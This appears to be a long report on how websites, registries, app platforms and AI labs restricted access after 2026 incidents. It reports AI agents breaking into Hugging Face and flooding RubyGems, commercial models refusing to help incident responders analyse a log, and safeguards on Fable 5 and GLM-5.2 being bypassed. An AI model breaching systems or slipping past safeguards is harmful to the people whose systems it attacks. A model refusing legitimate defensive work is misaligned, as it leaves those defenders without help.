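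Current readers also lose when sites block archives. More than 100 news articles a month rely on the Wayback Machine, by the archive's own count. The *New York Times* is among the publishers that now block it, although a *Times* researcher once told the Wayback Machine's director that it held *Times* material the paper couldn't find in its own archives.

### What is left to read

Common Crawl is more plausibly part of the dispute, because AI companies do train on its collection. By September 2025, 9.5% of the million most visited sites refused its crawler. Of the startups Mehri and colleagues studied, 13 refused the nonprofit Common Crawl and 11 refused OpenAI. Michael Nelson, a computer scientist quoted in The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, thinks the "good guys" have become collateral damage.

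Linguists and social scientists use Common Crawl because they can't afford to crawl the web themselves. For them, a biased collection may be worse than a small one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared 3,668 news outlets using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates outlets' accuracy and political leaning. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% disallowed OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. So did 58% of politically neutral outlets, 19.6% of left-leaning ones and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

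The text that remains seems to have shifted in the same direction. In FineWeb, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl's English pages, the share of text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025, while the share from sites that appeal mainly to one American party rose from 27.7% to 31%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that the refusals caused this, and partisan sites may have published more. Their paper also gives much larger increases for a different comparison, so I wouldn't rely on the exact size.

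They also found no fall in educational quality. The share of FineWeb that an automated grader classified as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. This is reassuring for people who want a model to explain topics like photosynthesis, but less so for researchers studying how newspapers covered an election.

### Can the losers buy their way back in?

Longpre, like Masnick, expects the barriers to favour the biggest companies, which can pay for access or find a way round them, while academics and small firms can do neither.

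There is good evidence that large AI companies can buy access. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) counts more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and others admit OpenAI's crawlers but refuse its rivals', which they attribute to licensing deals. Google may not have to pay, because it supplies about 88% of sites' referral visitors and few owners dare refuse its crawler. Cloudflare estimates that Google can read about twice as much as the other leading AI companies.

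Smaller companies and beginners can still get some web content. Perplexity and the French company Mistral are far smaller than Google, and both have deals with Wikimedia, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*. Wikimedia also offers a free plan with fewer updates and an open dataset for noncommercial AI training. You.com, a small search company, is working with Cloudflare on a way for agents to buy single articles. Most sites still allow all crawlers, so a beginner can build a useful one without paying.

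Academics fit Longpre's description better than small firms do, because they can't raise money against future sales as a startup can. Wikimedia, which exists to spread knowledge, chose to offer a free plan, but a newspaper group with falling sales has less reason to do so. A doctoral student may never get a reply to the first email, let alone negotiate 50 separate contracts as a large company's lawyers can.

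Honest crawlers are also at a disadvantage because they stop when a site asks them to, while a fetcher that poses as a browser may get through. Lee and Becker of Cloudflare acknowledge a version of this problem in *Your site, your rules*, where they concede that their system of trust may not reach beyond users "who can afford to be identifiable".

### A legal right to look

The European Union has given researchers a partial remedy. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public. Researchers can also apply to a national regulator for non-public data, such as records of what a platform recommended to its users. The rules for those applications took effect in October 2025.

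The right has been enforced at least once. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms had banned eligible researchers from scraping even data that any visitor could see.

But the right covers only research into certain serious risks within the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. The right gives small search companies nothing, and it doesn't help the Internet Archive save a local newspaper, because the newspaper isn't a very large platform and the archive isn't studying one of these risks.

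European copyright law goes further by letting research organisations and libraries analyse works they can lawfully read, even if a publisher's contract forbids it. Publishers may still protect the security of their networks. A site might try to justify a general ban on crawlers as a security measure, though the law requires such measures to go no further than necessary.

American law protects scrapers from some lawsuits but gives them no general right of access. In 2022 an appeals court held that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably wasn't hacking, and upheld an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking the scraper while the case continued. LinkedIn later won its claim that the scraper had broken the site's terms.

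I think a duty to admit archives would do more good than extending the European right to smaller platforms. Many countries already require publishers to deposit printed books with a national library, and some extend this to websites. A library collecting pages under such a law doesn't need each publisher's consent. It could also make recent articles available only on its premises, which would address much of publishers' worry about AI companies.

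### How much of this was about security?

Attacks by AI agents explain very little of this closure. The closures at Twitter, Reddit and CrowdTangle and the first wave of robots.txt refusals came years before the 2026 attacks. The number of news sites blocking the Internet Archive rose by more than half between January and May 2026, before anyone had blamed AI agents for the junk at RubyGems. Cloudflare announced its newest defaults on 1 July, about two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in.

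The operators' actions also suggest a financial motive. A robots.txt file can't keep out an attacker, so a site that adds a line to it isn't defending against a break-in. An owner who feared hackers would start by protecting the login page and the upload form, but Cloudflare's new defaults start with the pages that show adverts. Weiss and colleagues write that blocking created scarcity, which gave publishers leverage in negotiations, and that enforcement is no longer only a security concern.

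There are two partial exceptions. Crawlers can overload a site until nobody can use it, and the owner may not care whether the cause is deliberate or careless. Wikimedia and the open-source projects had that reason to limit crawlers, although Wikimedia now also sells access. Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, defended ending free API access by saying that scammers were using it to run bots and that a monthly fee with an identity check would clean things up. The fee did make it more expensive to run a bot through the API, but it also applied to academics who only wanted to read.

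Cloudflare's September defaults alone could account for many of the refusals that sites added in late 2026.

The attacks could still affect how long sites stay closed to crawlers. A publisher that blocks crawlers to get a better price will let them in when somebody pays, as several newspapers have done for OpenAI. Payment won't persuade an operator that blocks them out of fear. The blocking tools that publishers bought to strengthen their bargaining position are also already installed and easy to switch on.

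## What do small developers lose when platforms limit sign-ups, publishing and free computing?

Limits on opening accounts, publishing and running code are hardest on beginners and people who maintain software alone, because no employer pays for the services they use. Most of these limits take a newcomer a few minutes to get past, but they are a much bigger obstacle for someone who has no bank card or won't hand over an identity document. Some also shift hours of work onto volunteers.

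### Cryptocurrency miners on free test machines

Programmers usually want to test software as soon as they change it. With continuous integration, a company starts a temporary machine for each change, builds the software on it and runs the project's tests. By 2020 several companies offered this free to open-source projects, and the machines would run almost any program a project gave them.

Criminals used free computing platforms to run cryptocurrency miners, programs that earn small amounts of digital money by doing calculations. The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* described in May 2021 how a gang would open an account, mine until the free allowance ran out, then open another. The article lists ten affected providers, including GitHub, GitLab, Microsoft's Azure and the tiny Sourcehut. Honest users had to wait while miners filled the queues.

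*Crypto miners are killing free CI*, by LayerCI, one of the affected companies, estimates that a single mining machine earned only about $2.50 a month. Sixty machines running at once would have earned $150 a month, roughly a full-time wage in Vietnam, where one attacker seemed to live.

Travis CI, which many open-source projects used, was the first to cut its free service. Under *The new pricing model for travis-ci.com* (2020), public projects without a subscription got a one-time allowance worth about 1,000 minutes on a Linux machine. Projects that used it up could ask the support team for more, and the team would decide case by case.

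Travis's allowance of 1,000 minutes covered about five builds of EPICS, software that controls particle accelerators, at about 190 minutes each, by the estimate in a mailing-list message, *travis-ci.org service changes* (2020). Jeff Geerling, who had connected more than 200 of his own projects to Travis over eight years, writes in *Travis CI's new pricing plan threw a wrench* that he ran out of credits before he saw the announcement. A developer of SciPy, a scientific library for Python, said that losing Travis "caused months of pain" (Ralf, in *GitHub actions restrictions*).

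Travis CI later said it was confident the changes had brought abuse of its open-source service under control. But in October 2021 it reported that miners were still using up free trial credits, and it began asking new trial users for a bank card. Open-source users were exempt.

At LayerCI's rate, 1,000 minutes of mining earned about six cents. Miners still bothered, which suggests that opening another account cost them almost nothing. If a card check made each new account cost even a dollar, mining would no longer be profitable. The estimate is rough because earnings depend on the machine and the price of the currency. Card checks suit this kind of abuse because, as with spam, a small cost per attempt is enough to make it unprofitable. The same cost would do little to deter someone planning a break-in.

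From 17 May 2021, the code-sharing site GitLab required new free users to enter a credit or debit card before they could run tests on its shared machines (GitLab, 2021). It placed a temporary one-dollar authorization on the card but didn't charge it. Existing users and members of its education and open-source programmes were exempt. Anyone without a card could connect their own computer and run the tests there. In July, GitLab also capped free testing for new public projects at 50,000 minutes.

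GitLab said it would "never fully solve platform abuse" but was trying to make abuse harder and more expensive. In January 2022 it relaxed the card rule, but only for tests run on purchased computing minutes. The change helps newcomers who join a paying team, but not those who work alone.

GitHub kept its free service and added an approval step. Outside contributors propose changes to an open-source project by sending pull requests, which its maintainers can accept or reject. Some cryptocurrency miners hid their programs in pull requests so that a project's automated tests would run them on GitHub's machines at that project's expense. From April 2021, a maintainer had to approve a first-time contributor's pull request before any tests ran, and again after each later change to it. GitHub (2021) said it had spent thousands of hours fighting this abuse. In July, GitHub (2021) gave maintainers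 more control over when approval was required.

The SciPy developer who complained about Travis called GitHub's rule "a very small price to pay", but the rule didn't end mining. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, told critics that pull requests weren't the miners' main route, according to TechBeacon. Miners could open their own projects, where they didn't need anyone's approval. In 2022, Trend Micro's *Unpacking Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Miners That Abuse GitHub Actions and Azure Virtual Machines* found more than a thousand projects mining on GitHub.

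None of the three companies has published figures for abuse before and after its restriction, so we have only their word that the restrictions helped. None is known to have restored its old terms. In July 2026, GitHub added another check, which holds test runs in public projects if they look malicious until a maintainer approves them (GitHub, 2026). Most newcomers should never encounter it, because it screens for suspicious code, not new contributors. The maintainer must be logged in through the website to approve a run, so a thief who has only stolen a token can't do it.

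Smaller providers were less able to keep offering free testing. The Record reported that Sourcehut and Travis planned to end it, while GitLab was large enough to keep it. Microsoft stopped giving new open-source projects free testing on Azure and sent them to GitHub, which it owns. Beginners can therefore still test code for free, but they have fewer companies to choose from.

### Rules for registry accounts

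Package registries have mostly asked newcomers for effort instead of money. Since the start of 2024, PyPI has required every user to set up two-factor login, which requires a password and either a code from a phone app or a security key. The app is free and takes a few minutes to set up, and a stolen password is no longer enough to take over a popular package. But if a project's only maintainer loses both the phone and the backup codes, nobody can publish a fix while PyPI's staff sort out the account.

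Two-factor login protects an account from thieves, but it doesn't stop an attacker from opening new ones. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* describes a spam campaign from June 2025 whose first account used two-factor login. Two weeks later the spammer opened 207 accounts in four hours. More than 250 accounts then published 1,525 empty projects, 740 of them on a single day. PyPI found out on 8 July, when a user reported that an AI model had recommended a project that didn't exist.

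PyPI removed the spammer's projects, closed the accounts and banned addresses from inbox.ru, the email domain the spammer had used. It said it hoped to lift the ban once it trusted the provider to prevent abuse. The ban probably slowed the spammer for a while, but it also meant that honest programmers with inbox.ru addresses had to get new ones.

A limit on how much a new account may publish would have been fairer. The spammer's accounts published about six projects each. If PyPI had allowed new accounts one new project a week, the spammer would have needed several times as many accounts to publish at the same rate, and few beginners would have noticed the limit. Making new accounts wait a week before publishing would have achieved less, because the spammer had already left most of the accounts idle for nearly a week or longer.

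Short-lived tokens repeatedly take up a little of maintainers' time. In late 2025 npm, the JavaScript registry, cut the maximum life of a publishing token to 90 days. Someone who publishes through a script now has to replace its token at least four times a year. If they forget, an expired token may delay an urgent fix.

Trusted publishing, in which the registry issues a temporary key to a project's automated workflow, removes this chore. But it works only on services the registry supports. PyPI began with GitHub and later added GitLab and a few others. A maintainer who keeps code on a home server must keep using tokens or move to a supported host. Limits on free computing also restrict publishing, because a new GitLab user without a payment card can't use GitLab's shared machines and so can't publish from them.

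The added security is well worth the extra work for a package with millions of users, but less clearly so for a volunteer who does the same work to protect 40. PyPI has limited this burden by keeping trusted publishing optional.

### When volunteers can't keep up with contributions

Strangers can also wear out a project's maintainers by sending them too much to read. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that many other programs rely on. A few people handle its security reports, and the project used to pay a reward, called a bug bounty, for each real vulnerability.

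In 2025, curl began receiving AI-written vulnerability reports that looked like careful research but described no real flaw. By January 2026 the share of reports that proved correct had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5%, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), a Russian news report. Curl ended its bounty that month, after its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had tried several milder measures. LWN reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Public shaming helped somewhat, and he also banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day.

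Without a reward, people had less reason to send junk. Honest researchers lost the money too, a loss that matters more to a student than to someone whose employer pays for the work.

The team remained overloaded and accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, though it continued to accept ordinary bug reports and pull requests. Stenberg acknowledged that attackers would probably remain active that month.

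By autumn the problem had changed. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says the reports are now typically accurate, though much too wordy, so he no longer calls them slop. About ten arrived each day in one October week, and the team had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities to deal with. Identity checks or a ban on AI would do little good here, because curl's users are safer when the team hears about a real flaw, even if a stranger's agent found it.

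Curl's latest response was to open up its reporting process. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from 26 October people should report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Serious flaws will still be handled privately. Attackers can also read the public reports, so the change carries some risk. But more than 90% of recent submissions had been less severe than that, and a few exhausted people would otherwise have had to handle them all in private.

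After a steep rise in changes written with AI, Curl also limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they used AI. Stenberg (2026) complains in *Daniel's week* that some contributors don't seem to understand the code their agents produced. The restriction is mild because a beginner rarely has more than two changes waiting and doesn't have to prove anything.

Other projects ask newcomers to find a sponsor. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, accepts pull requests only from people the project has vouched for. GitHub also lets a project limit pull requests to its existing collaborators. Vouching saves maintainers from reading hundreds of lines of code that the sender may not understand. But beginners often use a first pull request to show what they can do, and these rules make them win trust before they can send one.

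Projects could stay open to more outside contributors if maintainers had help with the work. In one pilot, GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports with suggested fixes and sent them privately to six widely used projects. The maintainers have fixed more than half. Under this approach, whoever runs the AI checks its findings instead of leaving that to volunteers. But it depends on large companies choosing to pay for it, and the pilot covered only six projects.

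### Google's identity rule for Android developers

Android phones have always let people install apps from outside Google's store, a practice called sideloading. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity and register their apps, even if they never used its store. The rule covers certified devices, which include nearly all Android phones sold with Google's own apps.

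Google's *Frequently asked questions* says that verifying developers' identities makes it much harder for scammers to return after Google blocks their apps. For example, a scammer phones a victim, pretends there is an emergency and persuades them to install an app that empties their bank account. Without verification, the scammer can release another app under a new name once Google blocks the first. Google also says that malware is 90 times as common in sideloaded apps as on Google Play, according to daily.dev's *Android developer verification*, a summary of Google's announcement.

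The 90-fold figure supports acting against sideloaded malware, but it doesn't show that identity checks will work, because scammers can buy or borrow identities. It also combines very different sources of sideloaded apps, such as links in text messages and F-Droid, a nonprofit store that reviews free and open-source apps to exclude adverts and trackers.

F-Droid says it can't comply with Google's registration rule on its developers' behalf. According to a mailing-list copy of its statement, it can't make volunteers register with Google, and registering their apps itself would mean taking over the apps' identifiers and the exclusive right to distribute them. F-Droid warned that the rule would end the project in its current form. Ticong (2025), in *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree*, reports that an F-Droid board member called the rule a "choke point".

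The campaign group Keep Android Open argues that malware authors can register while dissidents and independent developers often can't, and that Google already scans phones for harmful apps, whoever wrote them. People can still install unregistered apps through a computer with a developer tool called ADB, or by turning on what Google calls the advanced flow, so the group's claim that there is "no opt-out" goes too far. To turn on the advanced flow, the phone's owner enables developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone, waits a day and confirms again.

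The one-day wait is a clever defence because a scammer who relies on panic will struggle to keep the victim panicked overnight. It also doesn't require anyone to show ID. But many people who would happily use F-Droid will give up before finishing the process. Google says that updating an unregistered app also requires the advanced flow or ADB, so someone who doesn't know this could keep using an old version with a security hole.

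LineageOS, which makes an independent version of Android, takes a sensible middle position on Android's developer verification. It says that the fraud is real and that restricting developers is "a convenient side effect" of solving it this way (quoted in Holwerda, 2026, *LineageOS and Android's upcoming developer verification*).

Google has since softened the rule by adding the advanced flow and a free account for students and hobbyists, and by raising the number of devices such an account can reach from 20 to 50. The first stage began on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and covers only seven stores, run by Google and phone makers such as Samsung and Xiaomi. Worldwide enforcement begins in January 2027 and will reach every source of apps over several months, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026). Google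 says registered apps already account for more than 99% of installs.

The rule has therefore not yet affected F-Droid. In September, F-Droid was preparing its biggest update in a decade (Mehta, 2026, *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*).

Google's rule is poor evidence that agent attacks are closing the internet, because the company announced it nine months before agents flooded RubyGems and justified it by citing scams run by humans. Still, it is the largest test so far of requiring publishers to identify themselves, and other operators will probably watch how many developers leave.

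### A student's first release

Suppose a 19-year-old student has a laptop, an Android phone and an email address, but no bank card. She has written a small Python package and a phone app that reminds people to water their plants. The table lists the requirements for each way of testing or publishing them.

| Route | Money | Card or documents | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package on PyPI | None | None, but two-factor login | Some email domains refused |
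| Tests on GitLab's machines | None | Bank card | 400 free minutes |
| Tests on her own laptop through GitLab | None | None | Laptop has to be on |
| Android app, student account | None | Legal name and address | 50 devices |
| Android app outside Google Play, full account | $25 | Photo ID, proof of address, verified phone number | None on installs |
| Android app on Google Play | $25 | Bank card; possibly government ID | Age 18 or over; testing period |
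| Unregistered Android app | None | None | Each user needs the advanced flow or ADB |

Publishing the package is easy. She confirms her email address, sets up the login app, creates a token and uploads the files from her laptop, which takes perhaps an hour the first time. She doesn't need GitLab's machines for any of this, but without a payment card she has to run her tests on her own computer.

The app is harder to publish. Google's *Register for limited distribution on Android devices* describes a free account that doesn't require an identity document. She still has to give her legal name and address through a Google payments profile, so the account would not suit someone who wanted to stay anonymous. Each person who installs the app has to authorize their device through a link or QR code. The fifty-device limit will cover her class and family, but not her whole university.

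To go further, she needs the full account, which requires a photo ID and proof of address, according to Google's *Register for full distribution*. A student who lives with her parents may have no utility bill in her name, though an insurance or bank statement might be accepted. She also has to find a way to pay the $25 fee. Google says it is working on alternatives to card payment.

She can't publish on Google Play for now because she has no credit or debit card. Google's *Get started with Play Console* lists only those cards for the fee and rules out prepaid ones. If she borrows her mother's card, Google may ask for a card and an ID in her own legal name, and it doesn't refund the fee if they are invalid. Once she has a card, she also has to find 12 people to test the app for 14 days in a row, according to AppSwap's commercial guide, *Google Play Personal Developer Account Requirements*.

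She could also put the unregistered watering-reminder app on her own website. Until the worldwide rule reaches her country, anyone can install it after the usual warnings. After that, users will have to turn on the advanced flow and come back the next day to install it.

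## Does restricting AI models and source code protect defenders?

After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face's staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruding agents. They wanted to use AI to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the attack commands in the log because, Hugging Face said, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". So the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines.

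Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company, a good reason to do it even if no commercial model had refused. The company added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, went further and wrote that defenders everywhere need more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones", as Soni and Singh report in *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that limiting American models on tasks Chinese models handle only makes the United States less competitive, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*.

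The safeguards on public models hindered the victim but did nothing to stop the attack, because OpenAI's test agents were running with some safeguards off. This case is unusual because an ordinary criminal who uses a commercial model runs into refusals and may lose the account.

OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders and urging others to apply. Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, and Hugging Face did not say whose models had refused. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, told Soni and Singh that the labs should decide who gets which abilities instead of refusing everyone. The labs have been moving toward selective access since the spring.

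### Two conditions

Restricting a hacking tool helps defenders if they get it before attackers do and attackers have few substitutes for it. The lead has to be long enough to find the flaws, write the fixes and get people to install them.

Suppose that each month after a fix is released, half of the machines still without it install it. If defenders have a five-month lead and the fix is ready on the first day, about 3% of machines are still exposed when attackers catch up. If the fix takes three months to write, 25% are still exposed. With a two-week lead, 71% are exposed even if the fix is ready on the first day. The rate is made up, and a phone that updates itself does much better than a forgotten server. But a short lead clearly doesn't help much unless repairs are fast.

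### Who may use the strongest models

Anthropic sells its most capable model as Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public and as Claude Mythos 5.2 to people and organisations it has vetted. The underlying model is the same, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Without vetting, you can still use the company's public models to review code, look for flaws in your own program and patch known problems. The safeguards may block attempts to analyse malware or check whether a flaw is exploitable.

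Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers for people who need more. OpenAI has two, under the name Daybreak.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it is for | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations with a paid plan | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Photo ID for individuals, business registration for organisations, secure logins |
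| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Evidence of security work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Test attacks on systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Defensive work | Identity and intended use; hardware security keys for individuals |
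| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Advanced test attacks and research on flaws | OpenAI's review; separate approval for its newest specialised model |

OpenAI's Red tier allows far more advanced work than its Blue tier. In August, the company measured how often its models complete advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while a specialised model available through Red completed 95%, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Blue removes a layer of blocking that can interrupt routine defensive work, but it makes little difference to someone who needs a working exploit. It doesn't reduce refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Red.

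Hugging Face's log analysis would now fall under Anthropic's lowest tier. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for that tier in two days, but the agents in July took administrator-level control in less than 13 hours. A company that waits for an attack before applying could therefore lose control of its systems before it gets a decision.

### Who gets left out

Access has widened a good deal. In April, Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By autumn, a volunteer open-source maintainer could apply for Defense Access with an identity document and a paid plan.

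Established companies can still get access much more easily. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can qualify with an industry accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers, so a talented graduate who set up alone last month would not qualify. Because of demand, reviews are also taking longer than Anthropic's two-week target.

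Foreign researchers face a less predictable test. Anthropic says it considers the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that someone will divert the model's abilities or compel access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, spy agencies or the police. These concerns are sensible, but they mean a careful researcher can be denied access because of her government's behaviour.

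Governments can also withdraw access from everyone at once. Early in June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos, and knew of no other developer that did. Days later it released Fable 5 with new safeguards. Somebody reported a way round them, and the Trump administration used export controls to block both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When Mythos 5 returned, it went first to a set of American organisations.

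More than 40 security specialists protested against the ban in an open letter. Their organiser, Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, said the White House had been alarmed by the model's ability to write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real. In the letter, the specialists said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). If that is right, the ban failed the substitutes condition from the start, because attackers could switch to another model. Defenders could switch too, but they had lost access to the best one.

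Even without a ban, small companies have trouble using the most advanced American models. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported in June that high prices and shifting rules made consistent use nearly impossible for them. Yet at least one in five of the previous year's incidents in Verizon's annual report hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. Most such companies need someone to install updates and switch off old accounts more than they need a model like Mythos.

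Critics also object to who decides which organisations get access. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that "the little guy tends to lose" under tiered access, whether a company or a regulator decides. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that selective access lets the labs make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls for independent audits and funded access for academics and civil society so that the developer no longer decides alone, though it doesn't call for a general release.

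Giving more people access carries a risk that the critics tend to overlook, because each new account can be stolen. In April, unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview when only a few dozen organisations were supposed to have it (Security Boulevard, *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, 2026). The hardware keys and expiring credentials are a nuisance for volunteers, but it would be odd to protect a hacking tool less well than a bank account.

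### What the chosen defenders have found and fixed

By early summer, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). This figure counts discoveries, and reporting a flaw to a maintainer doesn't protect anyone until the flaw is fixed. An unfixed flaw becomes more dangerous once attackers can find it too.

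OpenAI's specialised model found two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined them to break through one of V8's protective barriers, but OpenAI reported them to Google, which issued a fix. The same model also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. Those flaws could give an attacker extra privileges, and in August OpenAI was still working with the system's maintainers to disclose and repair them.

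Defenders without special access have also found many flaws. Axios reported in June that of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, the security company Aisle found six and Mythos Preview found one. Aisle combines commercial models with open ones it has trained further. This is a small sample from a single, heavily studied program, but it suggests that a good system built around ordinary models can compete with a restricted model.

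*The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, published by The Decoder, describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the analyses Anthropic had used to show off Mythos. In one of them, Aisle gave the models only the relevant code. Confirming a flaw in a given section of code is far easier than finding that section among millions of lines, so Aisle's result makes Mythos look less special than it is.

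Fewer models can substitute for restricted ones at the next step, turning a flaw into a working attack. British and American government institutes tested this in July on Kimi K3, then a new Chinese model from Moonshot AI. They gave it 41 known flaws in V8. The strongest models managed to run code of their choice using 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 managed it with none, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

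So the case for restricting exploit-writing is much stronger than the case for restricting the search for flaws. The labs roughly follow this distinction by reserving exploit-writing for their upper tiers. But their public models still sometimes refuse to help with malware analysis and incident response, and such refusals held up Hugging Face.

### How long the lead lasts

Open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a different index and finds a similar gap for GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai.

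In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, released in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Vetted defenders thus had about five months with Mythos 5 before anyone could download a comparable model.

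Closed models have improved in the meantime. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest hacking test. A bank with access to such models can stay ahead of an attacker who uses Kimi. But a shop with an unpatched server gains nothing from a better model that somebody else is using. The shop's risk depends on how capable the downloadable models are, and they keep improving even if they stay equally far behind the closed ones.

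Open models can be cheaper to run too. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it was measured against. DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed worse but cost only $1.19.

In August, Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access. The company says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). RubyGems took almost two months to repair one serious fault, so two weeks won't be enough for many maintainers to fix the flaws reported to them. The delay still helps, and three months would have helped more, though a rival lab might have released its own model first.

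### Can a government take open weights away?

The main argument against releasing weights is that the developer can't take them back, monitor how criminals use them or add better safeguards later. AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The safeguards on open models are also weak to begin with. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks during the joint tests. Some hackers got help from GLM-5.2 simply by saying they wanted to protect their company, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Closed models' safeguards can be defeated too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that get past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But the developers of closed models can patch them afterwards.

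Supporters of open weights argue that attackers will have capable models anyway, and that victims need one that nobody can switch off. The June ban and the July refusals both support this argument. Delangue says the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated, and it probably is, since most victims don't have Hugging Face's engineers or computers.

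After a run of disclosures of critical flaws that people nicknamed "Black October", Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, questioned his position in an essay, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He thinks the cyber risks of AI models have started to materialise. He also says reports of overstretched incident responders look like "the system working", because more people are now trying to patch the internet.

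The American government has been considering restrictions since at least July, when Axios reported that it was weighing a ban on open-source models. The debate concerns trade as well as security. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, or training its own models on their answers. Williams (2026) suggests in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's strategy of focusing on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

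In late July, the industry issued public letters on open weights and American leadership in AI. Almost every big name in the field signed, with "one notable exception", according to Willison (2026). In mid-August the administration still appeared to be considering its options, and no ban is known to have followed.

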